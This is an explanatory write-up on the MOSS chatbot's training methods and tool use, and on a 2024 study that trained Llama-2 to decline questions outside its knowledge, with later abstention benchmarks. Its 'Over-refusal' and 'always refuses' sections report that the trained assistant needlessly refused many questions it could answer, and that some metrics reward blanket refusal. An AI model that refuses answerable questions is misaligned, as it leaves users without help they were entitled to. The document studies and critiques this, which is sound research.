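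Their substitute, preference-aware training (PAT), turns the scores into text. The team took 100,000 conversations from the SFT data, used the preference model to score the last response in each, and sorted them by score into six groups labeled 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. It then put the label in front of each response and fine-tuned MOSS in the ordinary way. In the paper's example, a user asks what MOSS can do, and the response begins "I can answer questions, provide definitions". This response is in the group labeled 60, so MOSS trains on "quality: 60" followed by the response. Over many examples, MOSS learns what kind of text tends to follow each label. When someone uses the chatbot, the software always inserts "quality: 100" before MOSS starts to write.

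In terms of probability, SFT learns p(y | x), the chance of each response given the conversation. PAT learns p(y | x, s), where s is the tag. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, s = 100) ∝ p(y | x) · p(s = 100 | x, y)

Asking for the top score thus favors responses that were already likely and that the preference model would put in the top group. The method needs no reinforcement learning, and it doesn't need the preference model once the data is tagged. But PAT learns only from existing responses, whereas PPO can generate new ones and reinforce those that score well.

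The preference model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6 percent of held-out pairs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models differed so much in quality. They had considered comparing several responses from the same model, but found that even models such as gpt-3.5-turbo had trouble telling which was better. PAT depends on that kind of judgment, because the responses it tags come from the SFT data, nearly all of which gpt-3.5-turbo wrote. The preference model's success at telling gpt-3.5-turbo from text-ada-001 is little evidence that it could rank these responses.

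The preference model learned only from pairs of responses to the same conversation, so its training did not make scores comparable between conversations. PAT still sorts responses to different questions into the same six groups, so a tag of 60 could mean a mediocre answer or a good answer to a kind of question that tends to score low.

### How well did it work?

The team tested versions of MOSS on 1,200 real user prompts kept out of training. Against gpt-3.5-turbo, MOSS-SFT won 26.86 percent of the comparisons, tied 31.89 percent and lost 41.25 percent. It won about 70 percent of comparisons with the version from the first round of training, and about the same share against Chinese Alpaca, a 13-billion-parameter open model. These are good results for a university model, though the test prompts came from the same users as the training prompts, which favored MOSS over the outside models. The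 paper does not say who or what judged the responses.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, MOSS-SFT did about as well as the average human rater, a score Sun and colleagues describe as uncompetitive. On a test of common misconceptions, it did better than Alpaca, the English model that Chinese Alpaca was modeled on. It also produced the least toxic text of the five models compared.

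PAT and PPO both improved on MOSS-SFT in the user-prompt test, and the paper describes their results as comparable. This supports PAT as a cheaper option for a small laboratory, but it does not establish that PAT is as good as PPO in general, because the team compared it with only one PPO run of its own and considered PPO hard to tune.

The project's larger limit is its dependence on OpenAI, whose models wrote the conversations in both rounds, sorted the users' prompts and chose between responses. The launch page mentioned this indirectly, saying that MOSS "learns by talking to human and other AI models". Qiu had argued that China needed its own language models partly because ChatGPT was not available there, yet MOSS learned to converse largely by imitating ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues conclude that they showed it was feasible to build a ChatGPT with limited resources. Their work shows that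 a university could build a usable chatbot cheaply once a stronger one existed to copy, but not that it could have done so without one.

### Using tools

A model of this size stores relatively few facts and makes mistakes in arithmetic. Qiu addressed this by letting it look things up, as people do. The April version could use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator, which it learned to do from about 300,000 further conversations.

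Suppose a user asks for the perimeter of a pentagon with sides of 120, 80, 150, 180 and 240 centimeters. MOSS first writes a short note that this is a calculation and that the sides need to be added. It then writes a calculator command to add them, and stops. Ordinary software runs the command and inserts the result, 770, into the text. MOSS continues from there and writes the answer for the user. For a search, the software inserts summaries of the top three web pages from Google.

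A line at the start of the conversation shows MOSS which tools are on. The training data included conversations in which a tool was on but unnecessary, so that MOSS would not use one for every question. In tests with the right tool switched on, MOSS called the search engine for 99.3 percent of the questions, the calculator for 89.2 percent and the equation solver for only 52.3 percent. Sun and colleagues thought the last figure was low because people phrase requests to solve equations in too many different ways. With the calculator switched off, MOSS still called it 28.67 percent of the time, but the software could ignore the call.

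Tools clearly raised accuracy on factual questions and mathematics problems. MOSS still sometimes failed to call a tool when it needed one, passed it the wrong input, or used search results poorly.

### What the name covers now

In March 2024, Sun's home page announced OpenMOSS, the name the group has used since. OpenMOSS now describes itself as a research team under the Shanghai Innovation Institute, led by Qiu and working closely with Fudan and with his startup, MOSI Intelligence. Its recent models include MOSS-TTS, which reads text aloud and can imitate a voice from a recording, MOSS-Speech, which converses directly in speech, and MOSS-Audio, which answers questions about sound, as well as models that interpret video.

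## Teaching an assistant to say "I don't know"

MOSS's honesty training mostly covered facts about MOSS itself. An assistant can get those right and still invent the answer to a history question. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (ICML 2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues studied whether training could stop this kind of error, called hallucination. Cheng, who shared first authorship with Sun, had been mainly responsible for generating MOSS's training conversations, including the examples meant to make it honest and safe.

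The ten authors argue that a truthful assistant should give accurate answers where it can and decline the questions it cannot answer. They considered the ability to decline necessary because no existing method could guarantee to remove every factual error. Llama-2-7b-chat, the 7-billion-parameter Meta assistant they mainly worked with, almost never declined. The team found very few phrases such as "not sure" and "Sorry" when they searched its answers.

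The paper divides an assistant's responses into four categories:

| | It can answer the question | It cannot answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| It answers | Known known | Unknown unknown |
| It declines | Unknown known | Known unknown |

An unknown unknown is a wrong answer, and an unknown known is a needless refusal. The names refer to the assistant's beliefs about its own knowledge, but the experiments measure only its behavior. The truthful rate is the share of all questions that are known knowns or known unknowns.

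### Building the Idk dataset

To teach the assistant when to decline, the team first had to find out what it knew. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer about 87,600 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, ten times each. Because the model chose its words partly at random, its guesses would vary, but it should have been right nearly every time if it knew the answer. A program marked a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human judges about 90 percent of the time.

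The team counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and the target response was then one of the model's correct answers. For every other question, the target was a fixed sentence stating that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the assistant was not sure of the answer. The questions and their target responses made up the Idk dataset, short for "I don't know". The team labeled another 11,313 questions the same way for testing, and 45.05 percent of them counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat.

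Earlier researchers, including Saurav Kadavath and Stephanie Lin, had also used repeated answers to estimate a model's confidence. They trained models to report that confidence, while Cheng and Sun's team trained one to decline to answer.

Under this rule, even a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown. With lower thresholds, the trained assistant gave more correct answers but had a lower truthful rate. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a high threshold helps a model separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Part of the difference in truthful rate probably comes from the measure itself, because a higher threshold puts more questions in the unknown group, where both refusals and correct answers count as truthful.

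Each model needs its own Idk dataset because models differ in which questions they can answer. Another model's labels would teach Llama-2 to decline questions that it can answer but the other model cannot. If the labels only partly match what Llama-2 can answer, it might also learn to decline the kinds of question that usually get a refusal, even when it can answer them.

The team tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models of similar size. Its truthful rate was 74.75 percent with its own labels, about 69 percent with Mistral's and about 62 percent with Baichuan2's. But the other two datasets also contained more refusals, which would make any model more reluctant to answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from mismatched knowledge.

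### Prompting, fine-tuning and preference training

The simplest method was to tell the assistant, before each question, to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. This gave a truthful rate of 66.93 percent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Idk dataset raised it to 74.75 percent.

The team then tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate preference model. They fine-tuned the assistant on half of the Idk dataset and collected its responses to the questions in the other half. For a known question, they paired a correct answer, as the preferred response, with the refusal. For an unknown question, they preferred the refusal to a wrong answer. DPO minimizes

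L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

where y_w and y_l are again the preferred and rejected responses, π is the model in training and π_ref is the fine-tuned model it started from. This is the loss the MOSS team used for its preference model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score r(x, y). That term grows as a response becomes more likely than it was at the start. The loss therefore falls when training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

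DPO alone reached 66.14 percent because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal exactly. Adding the SFT loss with a weight of 0.01 raised the rate to 77.89 percent. The scoring program recognized refusals by their wording, so the lower figure may understate how often the model declined.

Best-of-ten sampling, the slower approach that the MOSS team had decided against, did slightly better, at 78.96 percent. In this method, a preference model trained on the same kind of pairs picked one of ten responses. The researchers also tried PPO and hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR). HIR puts a confidence level before each question, much as preference-aware training used quality tags. A user can change this level to make the assistant more or less cautious without retraining it.

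The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. Natural Questions is a set of 3,610 real Google queries that the team used only for testing. The bottom row, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what an assistant would score if it refused every question.

| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Correct refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
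|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 67.95 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 65.21 |
| HIR | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 72.30 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |

### Over-refusal

SFT raised the truthful rate by making the assistant refuse much more often, and correct answers fell from 37.36 to 28.57 percent of questions. The assistant needlessly refused 19.24 percent of all questions, or about 43 percent of the questions it knew, which it had earlier answered correctly ten times out of ten. But it gave wrong answers to only 6 percent of all questions, and about 83 percent of the answers it gave were right. Cheng and colleagues call the loss of correct answers a form of "alignment tax", meaning a loss of usefulness caused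 by training a model to behave better.

The training data may explain this. SFT only gives the model responses to imitate, and the same refusal was the target for a large share of the questions. Refusing was therefore a safe choice when the model was uncertain, and no example marked it as wrong. Preference training directly discourages needless refusals because it uses the refusal as the rejected response to every known question.

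DPO brought correct answers back up to 39.30 percent, slightly more than with the prompt alone. But the assistant declined to answer only about 70 percent of the questions it didn't know the answer to, compared with 84 percent after SFT.

The team also fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Its truthful rate was 80.55 percent, and needless refusals fell to 10.78 percent of questions. Cheng and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models are better at recognizing what they know. That may be so, but a model can also raise its truthful rate just by knowing more, and the larger model answered 57.78 percent of the questions correctly, about twice as many as the small one. It also answered more questions wrongly, 8.66 percent compared with 6 percent.

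### An assistant that always refuses

An assistant that refused every question would be right whenever it didn't know the answer, so its truthful rate would equal the share of questions it couldn't answer. That share is 54.95 percent on TriviaQA and 75.35 percent on Natural Questions, where Llama-2-7b-chat knew far fewer answers. The best method the team tested on Natural Questions, HIR, scored lower, at 72.30 percent.

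The team's third test, ALCUNA, has the same problem in an extreme form. Its questions are about invented entities, so no model can know the answers, and a model that always refused would score 100 percent. The assistant already declined 91.67 percent of them with the prompt alone, and 98.01 percent after SFT.

Cheng and colleagues concluded from these two tests that the assistant's training to decline questions it doesn't know the answer to carries over to new kinds of question. The assistant kept refusing, but the scores are weak evidence that it refused the right questions. The scoring also favors cautious methods. HIR and SFT had the highest truthful rates on Natural Questions but the fewest correct answers, between 15 and 16 percent, while the three preference-trained versions answered 20 to 23 percent correctly.

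The calculation weakens the main result on TriviaQA much less, since every method there beat constant refusal and best-of-ten sampling beat it by 24 points. After SFT, the assistant declined 84 percent of the unknown questions and 43 percent of the known ones. If it had only learned to refuse more often, it would have declined both kinds at about the same rate. The training therefore taught it to distinguish what it knew from what it didn't, though very unreliably.

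The published abstract fits this reading better than the preprint's did. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the trained assistant could refuse to answer most questions it didn't know the answers to. In the ICML version, they described the assistant as "more capable of declining to answer questions outside its knowledge scope". They also released their code, data and trained models as *Say-I-Dont-Know*.

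### Do current models still guess?

Researchers now often call this behavior abstention, which a journal survey quoted in the blog post *I Don't Know* defines as "the refusal to answer a query". One reason models don't abstain more is how people test them. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while a refusal earns none. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, pointed out that this scoring gives laboratories an incentive to train models that attempt every question.

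The firm's own test, AA-Omniscience, began with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business. It subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalize refusals. A guess with probability p of being right therefore gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

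This scoring rule avoids the weakness in the truthful rate. An assistant that refused everything would score 0, while Llama-2-7b-chat after SFT would score about 23 on TriviaQA (28.57 percent correct minus 6 percent wrong). A wrong answer also scores worse than a needless refusal, whereas the two count equally in the truthful rate.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, also comes with a hallucination rate, defined as

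wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

A rate of 50 percent means that a model gives a wrong answer to half of the questions it fails to answer correctly and declines the rest. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

The leading models differed widely on this measure in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates for two newer OpenAI models, 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so a model can know a lot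 and still guess often.

Carbon had a higher net score than Argon, 54 to 46, even though Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Carbon guessed more often but answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 65 percent correctly. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but its wrong guesses brought its net score below Carbon's.

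Developers can sometimes reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But it rose again to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Tests have also begun to give models some credit for not guessing when they are unsure. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of a model's score and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. The behavior that Cheng and Sun's team tried to teach in 2024 is still far from standard, even among models that know much more than Llama-2-7b-chat.

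### Other late doctoral work

Cheng and Sun had already worked together on measuring hallucination. In October 2023 they released HalluQA, a set of 450 questions designed to draw false answers from Chinese language models, with Cheng as first author and Sun as second. According to Cheng, 18 of the 24 models tested hallucinated in more than half of their answers.

Sun also co-authored two papers from early 2024 on other subjects, and he lists both among his highlighted work. One, led by Zhengfu He, studied Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The team broke the network's internal activity into simpler features and proposed a new way to trace the circuits that connect them. The other, led by Jiasheng Ye, dealt with the mixture of text used in pre-training. Ye and his co-authors fitted formulas to results from sample mixtures, then used the formulas to predict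 how well a model would do with an untried mixture before the full training run.

### Views on AI safety and governance

Sun gives no opinion on AI risk, safety or governance on his home page, and a brief search in Chinese found no talk, post or interview in which he does, though he may have given one elsewhere. The 2024 paper's warning that false answers could harm society is a joint statement by ten authors about hallucination, and doesn't show what Sun thinks about these wider questions.
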